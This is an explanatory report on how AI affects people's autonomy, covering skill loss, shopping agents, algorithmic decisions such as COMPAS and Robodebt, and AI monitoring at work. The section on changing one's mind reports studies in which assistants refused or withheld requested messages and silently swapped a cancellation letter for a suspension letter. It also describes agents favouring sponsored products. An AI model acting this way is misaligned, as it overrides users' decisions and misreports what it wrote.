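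None of this proves that AI is eroding skills across society. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* explains that usage data can show people applying the skills they have, but not whether they are developing new ones. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) tried to address this by following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site that does not enforce any limit on AI, from 2018 to 2025 and checking which of them reached in-person contests that ban it. The results fit the idea that people who used AI to support their practice still qualified, while those who used it to replace practice did not. But this was not an experiment, and more determined programmers may have been the ones who chose the better way to use AI.

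People also seem to check less when an AI answer is available. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI advice was usually wrong. People with access to it almost stopped answering "I don't know", gave wrong answers more often and were more confident in them. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, so some must have replaced correct answers with the AI's wrong ones. Paying people for accuracy partly corrected this, which suggests that they could still judge for themselves but often did not bother.

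Ordinary assistants are right far more often than the one in these experiments, so following their advice would often improve people's answers. The finding matters more when the assistant is wrong, because the user may not be looking for mistakes. In an experiment with 2,784 participants that Bengio and colleagues describe, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking.

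Bengio and colleagues also cite a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. But the participants rated themselves, and people who dislike demanding mental work may use AI more.

People can also lose a skill without losing much autonomy. When a doctor overlooks a polyp, the patient is harmed, but the doctor has about as much control over her own life as before. A programmer who can no longer judge the code she is responsible for has lost something closer to autonomy, because she has to accept whatever the assistant gives her.

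### Agents that shop and negotiate

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to find running shoes for under €100, and it buys a pair. If a shoe company pays the agent's developer for sales, the purchase involves the same conflict of interest as advice from an accountant who works on commission.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 participants chose an e-book. The researchers picked the sponsored titles at random. Far more people chose a sponsored book when a chatbot promoted it than when it was placed prominently in ordinary search results. But when participants were asked to choose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, the groups' choices did not differ significantly. The chatbot may have steered people towards books they liked just as much. It still did not meet the loyalty condition, because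 it favoured books for being sponsored, but the experiments do not show that it left people worse off.

An agent without a sponsor can also choose for bad reasons. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested for this by giving agents a mock shopping page with eight products and randomly changing their order, prices, ratings and labels, such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". Because the changes were random, researchers could tell how much each one affected the agents' choices.

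*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents pick products at the top of the page far more often than a rational buyer would. In its simulated market, a good position can add 1.30 points to a product's score, while differences in quality and price typically account for only about 0.15, so a seller would do better to pay for the top spot than to cut the price. The researchers assumed these numbers based on earlier studies, and newer models may behave differently. People also favour the top of the page, but their habits vary, whereas thousands of customers using the same agent would share its bias.

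Delegation also narrows what the user sees, much as a feed can. If the agent shows her only one pair of shoes, she cannot discover that she would have paid €10 more for a pair that lasts twice as long. The agent's questions can have the same effect. If it asks about colour and cushioning but never durability, it will search for what she happened to mention. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* examines this kind of steering, but only with simulated shoppers.

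An AI agent's loyalty to its user is even more important when it negotiates. To bargain over rent, the agent needs the highest figure the tenant would pay, which the landlord would like to find out. A tenant would not hire a human negotiator who also worked for the landlord, but she may be unable to tell whether one company supplies the agents on both sides.

### Changing one's mind

An assistant that remembers its user can save her from repeating herself, but it can also hold her to what she used to want. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects 118 public reports of assistants handling what users wanted well or badly. In one, an assistant refused to make a last image because the user had already announced several "final" attempts that day, and it called the requests procrastination.

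Yang then tested six AI models in conversations about whether to rehire a dismissed employee. After ten rounds of discussion, the user asked for a message that went against the direction the conversation had taken. The models withheld it in 73 of 270 runs. Yang also tested five models without the earlier conversation, and they wrote the message every time. In another scenario, a founder decided during the conversation not to take her company public and asked for an email telling the board. The models wrote that email in only 9 of 90 replies. They withheld it in 45, and in the other 36 they wrote to the board that the plan was merely on hold.

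Yang also ran an experiment with 360 people, who first worked with an assistant on a letter supporting an imaginary $10,000 investment. After bad news, they all decided to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. When it complied, 53 of 60 people sent the letter. Another version of the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change. Of the 60 people given this version, 45 sent the suspension letter and 7 sent a cancellation. They rated this assistant as no more inclined to question them than the one that complied.

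When the assistant objected openly, fewer people sent a letter (47% to 60%, depending on how it objected), but every letter they sent was a cancellation. Unlike a silent substitution, an open objection leaves the decision with the user, even if it slows her down.

The substituted letter appeared in full on the screen, so people could have noticed the change. Of the 45 who sent it, 34 said afterwards that they wanted to suspend the investment, and 11 still wanted to cancel. Some of the 34 may have changed their minds for their own reasons, since 43% of those with the compliant assistant also changed theirs. The assistant followed a script, and the money was imaginary, so people with real savings might read more carefully.

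Holding users to their earlier instructions is sometimes acceptable. One programmer in Yang's reports told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for complete code anyway, the assistant refused, and he was delighted. He had chosen the rule himself, so the refusal was more like a friend hiding a smoker's cigarettes at the smoker's request.

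### What people gain

Delegating to an AI assistant saves time, which is the main attraction for many people. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft, and 45% described doing familiar work faster. Whether the saved time adds to their autonomy depends on who decides how it is used. A parent who spends a saved hour with her children has gained something she values, but an employee whose manager fills that hour with more tasks may not have.

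The survey also found that 36.9% of the developers described doing work they couldn't do before, which is a more direct gain in agency. But the figure is self-reported by developers at a company that sells AI tools, and people who can produce something are not necessarily able to judge it.

AI can do more for people who would otherwise have no advice at all. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer, for example, may learn from a chatbot that she has a right to appeal an eviction notice and a deadline for doing so. Bengio and colleagues find that AI can make complex medical and public health information easier to understand. They also report that specialised chatbots, available at any hour, bring small to moderate improvements in managing depression. General use looks less promising. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI that found no discernible long-term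 benefit to well-being.

For many disabled people, an assistant takes the place of help from another person. A blind man can have one read out his bank statement without showing it to a neighbour, and a woman who cannot use her hands can book a train by voice. The worry about lost skills hardly applies to them, because the assistant does something they could not do themselves. But the blind man cannot look at the statement to check what the assistant read out, so he depends more than most users on it being accurate and acting in his interest.

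## What is owed to people when an algorithm decides about them?

A person who dislikes her AI assistant can stop using it. She has much less choice when a bank, a welfare agency or a court uses software to make a decision about her. The institution picked the system, and she may not know it exists. She delegated nothing, so the conditions for good delegation don't protect her. This section is about how the institution ought to treat her.

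### How a score becomes a decision

A lender's software uses records of past loans to find which facts about borrowers, such as unpaid phone bills, tended to go with default. It then uses those facts to estimate how likely a new applicant is to default. Someone then has to set a cut-off. Suppose a loan earns the bank €60 if the borrower repays and costs it €940 if she doesn't. The bank breaks even at a 6% chance of default, since 0.94 × €60 and 0.06 × €940 both come to €56.40. At 8% it would lose €20 per loan on average, so it refuses applicants with that risk.

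A credit score can be accurate in the sense that 8 of every 100 applicants who get it would default. If a bank rejects all 100, it turns away 92 people who would have repaid, and none of them can prove it. The bank's cut-off depends on its profit margin, so a public lender trying to help people start businesses could use the same scores and accept all 100.

In courts, a risk score usually goes into a report, and the judge decides how much weight to give it. Benefit agencies sometimes use software that applies a formula to a person's records and sends that person a bill, without predicting anything.

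### Could she reasonably endorse the system?

In *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), Rubel, Castro and Pham argue that an algorithmic decision can wrong someone even when it is accurate. They hold that respecting people's autonomy means treating them according to principles they could reasonably endorse, because the principles either fit their values or set fair terms for living together. People don't have to like the result. For example, a borrower who has ignored her debts for years can still endorse the rule that gets her next loan application refused.

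Whether people can endorse a system depends partly on how reliable it is, how much is at stake, and whether it evaluates them on things they are responsible for. Rubel and colleagues imagine a perfectly reliable measure of pupils' progress that gives a teacher a low score because her classroom has no air conditioning. She could accept the score as private feedback, but not as grounds for losing her job. A system must also not put an unjustified extra burden on some groups.

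People are also owed information about the decision. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move in with her after an accident left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. Her landlord used a screening product called CrimSAFE, which reported that Mikhail had a disqualifying criminal record but gave no details. He had never been convicted of anything. The manager turned him down without knowing what he was supposed to have done, and Arroyo could not dispute the accusation because nobody had told her what it was.

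Rubel and colleagues give two reasons why she was owed an explanation. She needed information to correct the record or limit the damage, and she had a claim to understand what was happening to her family, even if it was too late to change it. The second reason usually requires less technical detail. It might be enough to know that software made the check and did not account for Mikhail's condition.

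Correction matters as well as disclosure. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost a job at the Red Cross because a background-check company confused her with a woman in Illinois who had the same name and had faced a drug charge. Taylor discovered the error, but the company said it could not alter its data sources, so its next "instant" report would repeat the mistake.

The weak point of the theory is the word "reasonably". A careful young man pays more for car insurance because other young men crash, and he isn't responsible for his age. Many people would still call this fair, since the alternative is to charge safer groups more. Rubel and colleagues can agree, because they think we have to weigh a complaint against the burdens other people would bear. But then an institution can use the test to identify which considerations matter, though not always to decide how to balance them. Someone who judges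 policies only by their total harms and benefits could take much the same considerations into account. The two approaches differ when a system helps many people a little by treating a few very unfairly. Laitinen and Sahlgren similarly treat respect for autonomy as a duty that only weightier duties can override, so savings on administration would rarely justify overriding it.

### State v. Loomis

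In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge cited the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison.

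Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the developer, Northpointe, kept its method secret, and that the scores described groups of people rather than him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in 2016. It reasoned that he could check his questionnaire answers and the public records behind the scores, and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. But it ruled that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison, and it required future reports to carry written warnings about the tool's limits.

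Loomis could check what went into the score, but not which answers had raised it, so he couldn't argue that the tool had given some fact about him too much weight. The warnings don't fix this, because a judge learns from them to be careful but not where a particular score might be wrong.

Rubel and colleagues conclude that defendants could not reasonably endorse the use of COMPAS in sentencing. Researchers associated with Northpointe, the tool's developer, put its accuracy at about 68%. The questionnaire asks how old the defendant was when his parents separated and whether a parent or sibling has been in jail, things he can hardly be responsible for. Northpointe warned against using the tool for sentencing. A defendant would have much less to object to if a probation service used the same score to offer him drug treatment.

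They side with the court against another of Loomis's complaints, that the tool took his sex into account. Women reoffend less often than men, so a tool that ignored sex would overestimate women's risk.

The question of extra burdens on some groups is harder. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white ones. Northpointe replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Rubel and colleagues use a simplified example to show how both can be true. A tool puts 200 of 300 Black defendants and 50 of 150 white defendants in its high-risk group. For both races, 80% of the high-risk group and 20% of the low-risk group reoffend, so the labels mean the same for everyone. Yet 40 of the 300 Black defendants (13%) are labelled high-risk and don't reoffend, compared with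 10 of the 150 white defendants (7%).

Suppose both groups use drugs at the same rate, but police search Black people more often. The tool would then predict arrests accurately, and because of that accuracy, it would carry the effects of the unequal searches into sentencing.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how much harm simple automation can do. It used basic arithmetic and no machine learning.

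The welfare agency, Centrelink, based each fortnight's benefits on what a person earned in that fortnight. The tax office held only annual totals. Robodebt compared the two sets of records, and Centrelink asked people to explain any mismatch. If they didn't provide detailed proof of their earnings, the software divided their annual income by 26 and used the result as their earnings for every fortnight.

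Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, and a claimant loses 50 cents of it for every dollar she earns above A$150. A woman works for half the year, earning A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly receives A$500 in each of the other 13, a total of A$6,500. The software averages her annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, which would have entitled her to only A$75. It therefore calculates that she should have received 13 × A$75 = A$975, and bills her for the remaining A$5,525, although she owes nothing.

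Averaging income gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage, but many people claim benefits because their income is unsteady. Before Robodebt, staff would often contact employers to check a mismatch. Robodebt left this to recipients, who had to find payslips that could be several years old or accept the debt. The law required the government to show that a debt existed, so the scheme in effect reversed the burden of proof. Removing the staff checks also let the number of reviews grow from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

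In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this.

Some people won individual challenges. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and because the tribunal didn't publish such rulings, other recipients never heard of them. The scheme ended only after Deanna Amato took her case to the Federal Court, where the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was invalid. It later refunded the money it had collected and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

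In 2023, a royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Families told the commission about relatives who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The commission also found that government lawyers had warned about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began.

Recipients could not have endorsed Robodebt on any of the grounds Rubel and colleagues list. The case also complicates the argument for letting people challenge decisions. Appeals catch errors and give people some say over what happens to them, but they mostly help those with the time, records and confidence to use them. When a formula is wrong for thousands of people, a successful appeal should lead the institution to recheck the other cases.

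### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on her explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

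Often one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A German woman whose loan application failed asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrets, and said that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had the court ruled otherwise, the agency would have owed her no explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't have given her one because it didn't know how the score worked.

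In February 2025, the court ruled on what an explanation must contain, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to a clear account of which personal data the assessor had used and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. If the assessor claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

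An explanation of that kind would have given Loomis what he lacked. It serves both purposes that Rubel and colleagues identify, because a customer who learns that an old address lowered her score can correct the address and judge whether the refusal was fair.

Companies can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Dutch judges rejected this approach in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

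The EU may now relax the rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Its version of Article 22 would drop the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions and list the conditions under which organisations may make them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also widen the contract exception. A person can currently argue that automation wasn't necessary because a human could have decided just as well, but that argument would no longer be enough by itself.

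The member states' governments have resisted some of this. The Council of the EU's compromise text of 21 May (2026) restored the "right not to be subject" and kept the safeguards of human intervention and contestation. Barczentewicz (2026), who wanted the reform, complains in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that this draft moved the wording on necessity to a recital, an explanatory passage that can guide courts but doesn't bind them. The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks can start once the European Parliament has settled its own position. Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November, so the existing Article 22 remains the law.

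In a less prominent change that could matter as much, the Commission wants to let organisations refuse requests for personal data when people make them for purposes other than data protection. Those purposes could include gathering evidence for a dispute, and people who suspect an unfair decision often need such a request to find out what happened. The Council's May text is narrower and would allow refusal only where the organisation can demonstrate an "abusive intention".

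### Are human decisions any better?

Human decision-makers can be opaque and inconsistent too. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%. No applicant could reasonably endorse a system in which so much depends on which judge she gets. The judges' written reasons may not explain the difference, because people often don't know what influenced their decisions.

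Software can be more consistent than people, and sometimes more accurate. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, compared New York judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions and estimated that using the algorithm could reduce the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42% without increasing crime. Investigators can also test software in ways they can't test a judge, for example by changing one fact about a person and rerunning the case.

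This is a good reply to anyone who thinks human decisions are acceptable by default. It is a weaker reply to Rubel and colleagues, whose test applies to bureaucracies as well as algorithms. It also assumes that someone can inspect the software, which Loomis could not. Consistency is good only when the rule is sound. Robodebt applied the same mistake across a whole country, while a harsh judge harms only the people who come before her.

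### What would a right to a human decision add?

If a decision is accurate, explained and open to challenge, it isn't obvious why a human should have to make it. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), doubts that people have such a right and suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve them better. A loan applicant whose experience leads her to expect prejudice from a loan officer may prefer that software make the decision.

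A human reviewer can accept a reason that nobody listed in advance. A manager who had seen Mikhail Arroyo's file and met him might have realised that a criminal record, even a real one, was weak evidence that a man who could not walk was dangerous. An automated appeal could correct a false entry in his record, but it could consider his condition only if its designers had thought to include it. The manager in his case had the authority to make an exception, but CrimSAFE hadn't given him the information he needed. Adding a person achieves little when that person lacks the relevant information, especially as reviewers tend to defer to software.

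A human can also answer for the decision. This matters most in punishment, which is partly a way for a community to hold someone responsible for what he did. A judge who sends a man to prison has to give reasons in public and can be criticized for them. Software can generate a list of reasons, but nobody can hold it responsible if they are bad. For a €10-a-month phone contract, a customer would probably lose little if software decided first, as long as she could reach someone with the power to overrule it.

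## What does AI monitoring at work do to workers' autonomy?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to instruct, monitor, evaluate, reward or discipline workers. It mainly affects the agency side of autonomy. It can leave workers with less say over how they do their jobs and fewer chances to object when a judgement about them is wrong. A bank or a court usually decides about a person once, but an employer can use software to judge a worker dozens of times a day, and the worker depends on that employer for income.

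Employees don't have full control over their work, because they agree to follow instructions in return for pay. Monitoring also predates AI, since observers following the methods of the engineer Frederick Taylor were timing workers with stopwatches in the early 1900s. A fair assessment of AI monitoring therefore compares it with supervision by people, which can also be petty and intrusive.

### From a phone call to a pay packet

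Software was already routing and recording calls in the late 1990s, when scholars wrote that a call-centre operator had "an assembly line in the head". *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) describes what AI has added in British telecoms and finance companies. Suppose Leanne answers calls for one of these companies, a broadband provider.

The software records and analyses every call. Supervisors used to listen to only a sample, so Leanne could expect that nobody would assess most of her conversations. Now she can't have a bad ten minutes in private, even when she has a cold or has just had bad news from home.

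The software then uses sentiment analysis to estimate how positive or negative each conversation was. Developers and managers typically tell staff that it analyzes only the technical content of a call. Many union representatives suspect that it also reacts to tone and accent, and that it may put neurodiverse staff at a disadvantage. Some workers have seen their scores drop without explanation. Since Leanne doesn't know what raises her score, she has to guess. She may give up the joke that usually calms angry customers, or stop letting a lonely caller finish his story. She has lost much of her discretion over how she handles calls, even though nobody has ordered her to change her method.

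Leanne's employer can also rank her against her colleagues. Suppose calls about faults score 55 out of 100 on average, whoever answers them, because the customers are already angry, while calls about new contracts score 80. If half of Leanne's calls are about faults, her average is 67.5. A colleague who is no better at the job but gets only one fault call in ten averages 77.5. Unless the software adjusts for the type of call, Leanne ranks below that colleague because another program sent her more fault calls. If the ranking also counts speed, she has a reason to hurry the customers who most need time, and she loses discretion over her pace.

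Finally, the scores affect her pay. Union representatives told Pannini and Benassi that sentiment-related measures can change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%. If Leanne's bonus is normally £300 a month, she could lose £120. In some call centres she could ask a manager to review a bad score, but in others this is hard to arrange. Many managers also have a limited understanding of the algorithms. Without a review, Leanne can't point out that the customer's line had been dead for nine days, which a supervisor would have heard by listening to the call.

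These accounts come from interviews with union representatives at eight call centres. People tend to go to their union when something has gone wrong, so the interviews are better evidence of how the harm happens than of how often it happens. The 40% figure comes from the representatives, and payroll records might show a different one.

### How common is it?

The broadest comparison between countries comes from an OECD survey of 6,047 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States. Between June and August 2024, mid-level managers answered questions about 15 uses of software, from setting schedules to punishing poor performance. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) gives the detailed results. The European figures in the table are averages for France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

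| Firms that use software to | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct, monitor or evaluate workers in any way | 90% | 79% |
| Monitor the speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| Monitor the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails | 55% | 6% |
| Reward good performance | 83% | 13% |
| Sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% |
| Show staff a leaderboard | about 50% | 7% |

The first row shows similar adoption rates for American and European firms, but as Stan points out, it counts a firm with only rota software as an adopter. More than three-quarters of the American firms put such tools to ten or more of the 15 uses, while European firms typically had three to five. In Japan, 40% of firms had at least one such tool, and 1% used software to sanction workers.

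The OECD's 67% figure includes firms whose tools only partly automate a manager's task, so a program that flags slow workers for a manager to deal with could qualify. The figure therefore doesn't mean that software punishes people by itself in two-thirds of American firms.

According to Stan, the OECD attributes the gap between America and Europe to regulation. That is plausible, since elected works councils in Germany have a legal right of co-determination over technology that monitors staff, and employers in Italy generally need a union agreement or official permission to install equipment that could monitor staff remotely. But a comparison of six countries can't separate the effect of such laws from the effects of union strength, management culture, or managers' willingness to admit to unpopular practices.

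Many workplace monitoring tools are not AI. The OECD's definition of these tools includes software that only collects data about workers, and a simple timer can show that a warehouse worker took six minutes between two parcels. She loses the same control over her pace whether the program is a neural network or a spreadsheet, though for a regulator the difference may determine whether the law applies.

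Estimates of how common algorithmic management is across Europe as a whole vary widely. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) compares several surveys. One from 2024 found that 42.3% of EU workers were subject to it, ranging from 27% in Greece to 70% in Denmark. A Eurobarometer survey put the average at 51.3%, while a survey of enterprises found that 14.5% of firms used it. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the surveys differed in their questions and respondents, and a few large employers can account for many workers.

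A newer Eurobarometer survey, from October 2026, covered small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies in the EU. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reports that 42% of the companies used AI or algorithmic management and that 36% named performance monitoring among their current applications. Nearly half of the employers distrusted AI for staffing decisions.

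Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 workers in British call centres in November 2025 and found that 81.3% of agents in telecoms and finance were subject to constant voice recording. Such recording typically includes sentiment analysis.

### Do people feel freer when a machine is watching?

Monitoring by software could feel worse than monitoring by a person because software can't understand the circumstances, or better because no colleague is watching. Two teams have tested this, and their results conflict.

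*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) found that people felt they had less autonomy when monitored by AI than when monitored by a person. In one of its four experiments, groups of students met on Zoom to think up themes for a theme park. After three minutes, each group received a message that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Some groups believed the message came from an AI monitor, and others believed it came from a research assistant. The AI monitor was actually a Zoom account that the researchers had named "AI Technology Feed". The students then worked alone on attractions for the park. Those who thought an AI was monitoring them came up with an average of 6.1 ideas, compared with 8.4 for the others. About 31% of them criticised the surveillance afterwards, compared with 7% of the others.

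In that experiment, the human monitor had come and gone and had spoken to the students, while the supposed AI stayed throughout and sent text. Schlund and Zitek therefore repeated it with each monitor staying throughout and sending written messages. The gap shrank, but students with the AI monitor still produced fewer ideas (6.2 against 7.7). They also rated their autonomy lower, at 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7 compared with 4.6. However, the students who felt less autonomous were not the ones who produced fewer ideas. The AI may instead have discouraged students or made it harder for them to concentrate.

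The fourth experiment is closest to Leanne's job. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 American adults to imagine selling products by phone for a company that analysed a sample of their calls. When the company used the analysis to evaluate them, people expected less autonomy if an algorithm analysed the calls (2.49) than if a human did (2.85). When the company used it to give them feedback for their own development, the difference disappeared (3.18 for an algorithm and 3.03 for a human).

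Raveendhran and Fast (2021) ran five experiments with about 3,500 people for *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* and found that participants preferred being tracked by technology to being tracked by other people. In the first, students chose how an app would monitor them during a test, and 79% picked the version run by an algorithm over the one that also involved a human analyst. In the second, 215 business students compared two job offers that differed only in who analysed data from a badge that tracked employees' social interactions. They were more willing to take the job where an algorithm analysed the data. They also expected more autonomy in that job (2.71 versus 2.29 on a 7-point scale), apparently because they worried less about being judged.

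The difference in purpose explains part of the conflict. An algorithm that only gives someone private feedback can't do her much harm if it misunderstands her, and no person is there to think badly of her. But purpose can't be the whole explanation, because some of the 1,101 participants in Raveendhran and Fast's third experiment read that their company would use the data for personnel decisions, and they still found tracking by technology more acceptable.

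A better explanation may be that the software was used differently in the two sets of experiments. In Raveendhran and Fast's, it collected and analysed data, and the company made any decisions. In Schlund and Zitek's, it also evaluated people. People seem to fear embarrassment in front of a human observer and misjudgement by a machine. If software only monitors them, the fear of embarrassment matters more, but if it also evaluates them, the fear of misjudgement may outweigh it. Raveendhran and Fast themselves note that people who accept tracking by technology may still object when it makes personnel decisions on its own.

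The human observers also differed. It is normal in a call centre for a supervisor to listen to a few finished calls. Having someone in the personnel department study data on an employee's conversations throughout the day is much more unusual, so an algorithm could seem better by comparison. Neither team designed its experiments to separate these explanations.

In real call centres, workers may face both fears at once. The software scores Leanne's calls without information about the circumstances, and her manager then sees the scores. Raveendhran and Fast's participants found technology attractive because no human was observing them, but Leanne doesn't have that comfort. Pannini and Benassi found less hostility to sentiment analysis where workers could easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it. This fits Schlund and Zitek's account, because a manager can consider circumstances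 that the score leaves out.

Participants in both teams' studies were at best lukewarm about any kind of monitoring. In Raveendhran and Fast's fourth experiment, 82% of those who imagined a workplace without monitoring liked their situation, compared with 47% of those tracked by technology and about 41% of those tracked by a person.

All these experiments measured how free people felt or expected to feel, usually in an imaginary job, but someone can feel free while having little control. On Marina Oshana's account, described earlier, a worker's autonomy depends on how much power she actually has over her work. Raveendhran and Fast warn that if software feels less intrusive than a supervisor, employees may agree to far more tracking than they would accept from a person. Tracking that they hardly notice could then reduce their autonomy more than a supervisor they resent would.

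### Effects on health and performance

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 70 samples of people under electronic monitoring and reported each relationship as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Monitoring was associated with slightly lower job satisfaction (−0.10), slightly more stress (0.11) and slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting the employer's resources (0.09). It had practically no relationship with performance (−0.01).

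These effects are small: a correlation of 0.11 means monitoring accounts for only about 1% of the differences in stress between people. But the average covers very different practices, and the harm may be greater where monitoring comes with performance targets, as Leanne's does. Siegel and colleagues also think laboratory studies underestimate the effects in real workplaces. In one such study, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, which tells us little about workers who expect to be monitored until they retire.

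The evidence on algorithmic management specifically is newer and mostly comes from surveys. Aloisi and De Stefano cite a study by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, that links algorithmic performance monitoring to more job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family life. In a Norwegian survey published by FEPS, a think tank close to Europe's centre-left parties, algorithmic management was associated with less autonomy, heavier workloads and more stress. Surveys like these can't show that the software causes these problems, because companies that already push their staff hard may be the most likely to buy it. A causal link is still plausible, because psychologists have long argued that high demands do more damage when people have little control over how they meet them.

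Employers have a reasonable case for some monitoring. A sensor that detects a lorry driver falling asleep protects him and everyone else on the road, and a location tracker can help rescuers find an injured worker. Kalischko and Riedl (2021), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, list worker safety among the main potential benefits, along with higher productivity and better planning. But the same tracker can show how long a worker spends in the toilet. Whether it protects or controls her depends on what the employer is allowed to do with the data.

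Employers also argue that software is fairer. A supervisor who listens to five calls may catch Leanne's worst afternoon or just dislike her, while software can assess all her calls by the same standard. Participants in Raveendhran and Fast's fifth experiment considered feedback from technology more trustworthy and less biased. Monitoring can also help people whose colleagues cheat. Raveendhran and Fast cite research by Lamar Pierce and colleagues in which honest employees became more productive after their employer introduced monitoring, apparently because they felt the workplace had become fairer.

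As with Robodebt, though, consistency helps only if the rule is sound. Software that misreads a Glaswegian accent will do so on every call. In the OECD survey, American managers commonly thought such tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the tools had at least one concern about them. The most common concerns were that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision (28%), that managers couldn't follow the software's logic (27%) and that the tools didn't adequately protect workers' health (27%).

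The productivity case for AI monitoring is mixed. *The Invisible Eye*, which uses two field studies to examine call centres, is the most relevant study.

It found that agents whose employers assessed them at shorter intervals scored higher on call quality. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance*, followed 223 employees in China and also linked monitoring to better performance, whether its purpose was to develop staff or to prevent misconduct. Yet the average relationship between monitoring and performance across Siegel and colleagues' samples was close to zero. Monitoring may help with some tasks and hurt with others. Employees who take it as a sign of distrust may also put less effort into work that isn't measured. And when agents improve on a call-quality score, they may be serving customers better, or they may have learned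 how to raise the score.

The tools can give managers more autonomy. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said the software improved their decisions, partly because it gave them more autonomy in making them. Leanne's manager may have gained some of the discretion Leanne lost, although a manager who can't explain the scores hasn't gained much.

### What the law covers

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its agents' anger, but the ban does not cover software that analyses only written text. A call centre may also track its customers' emotions. If Leanne worked in Dublin, her employer might therefore be able to score transcripts of her calls, or measure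 how angry her customers were and count that against her.

The AI Act also classifies some AI systems used in employment as high-risk. Pannini and Benassi report that its human oversight requirement for algorithmic management will apply from December 2027. None of these rules cover tools outside the Act's definition of AI, such as the timer in the warehouse.

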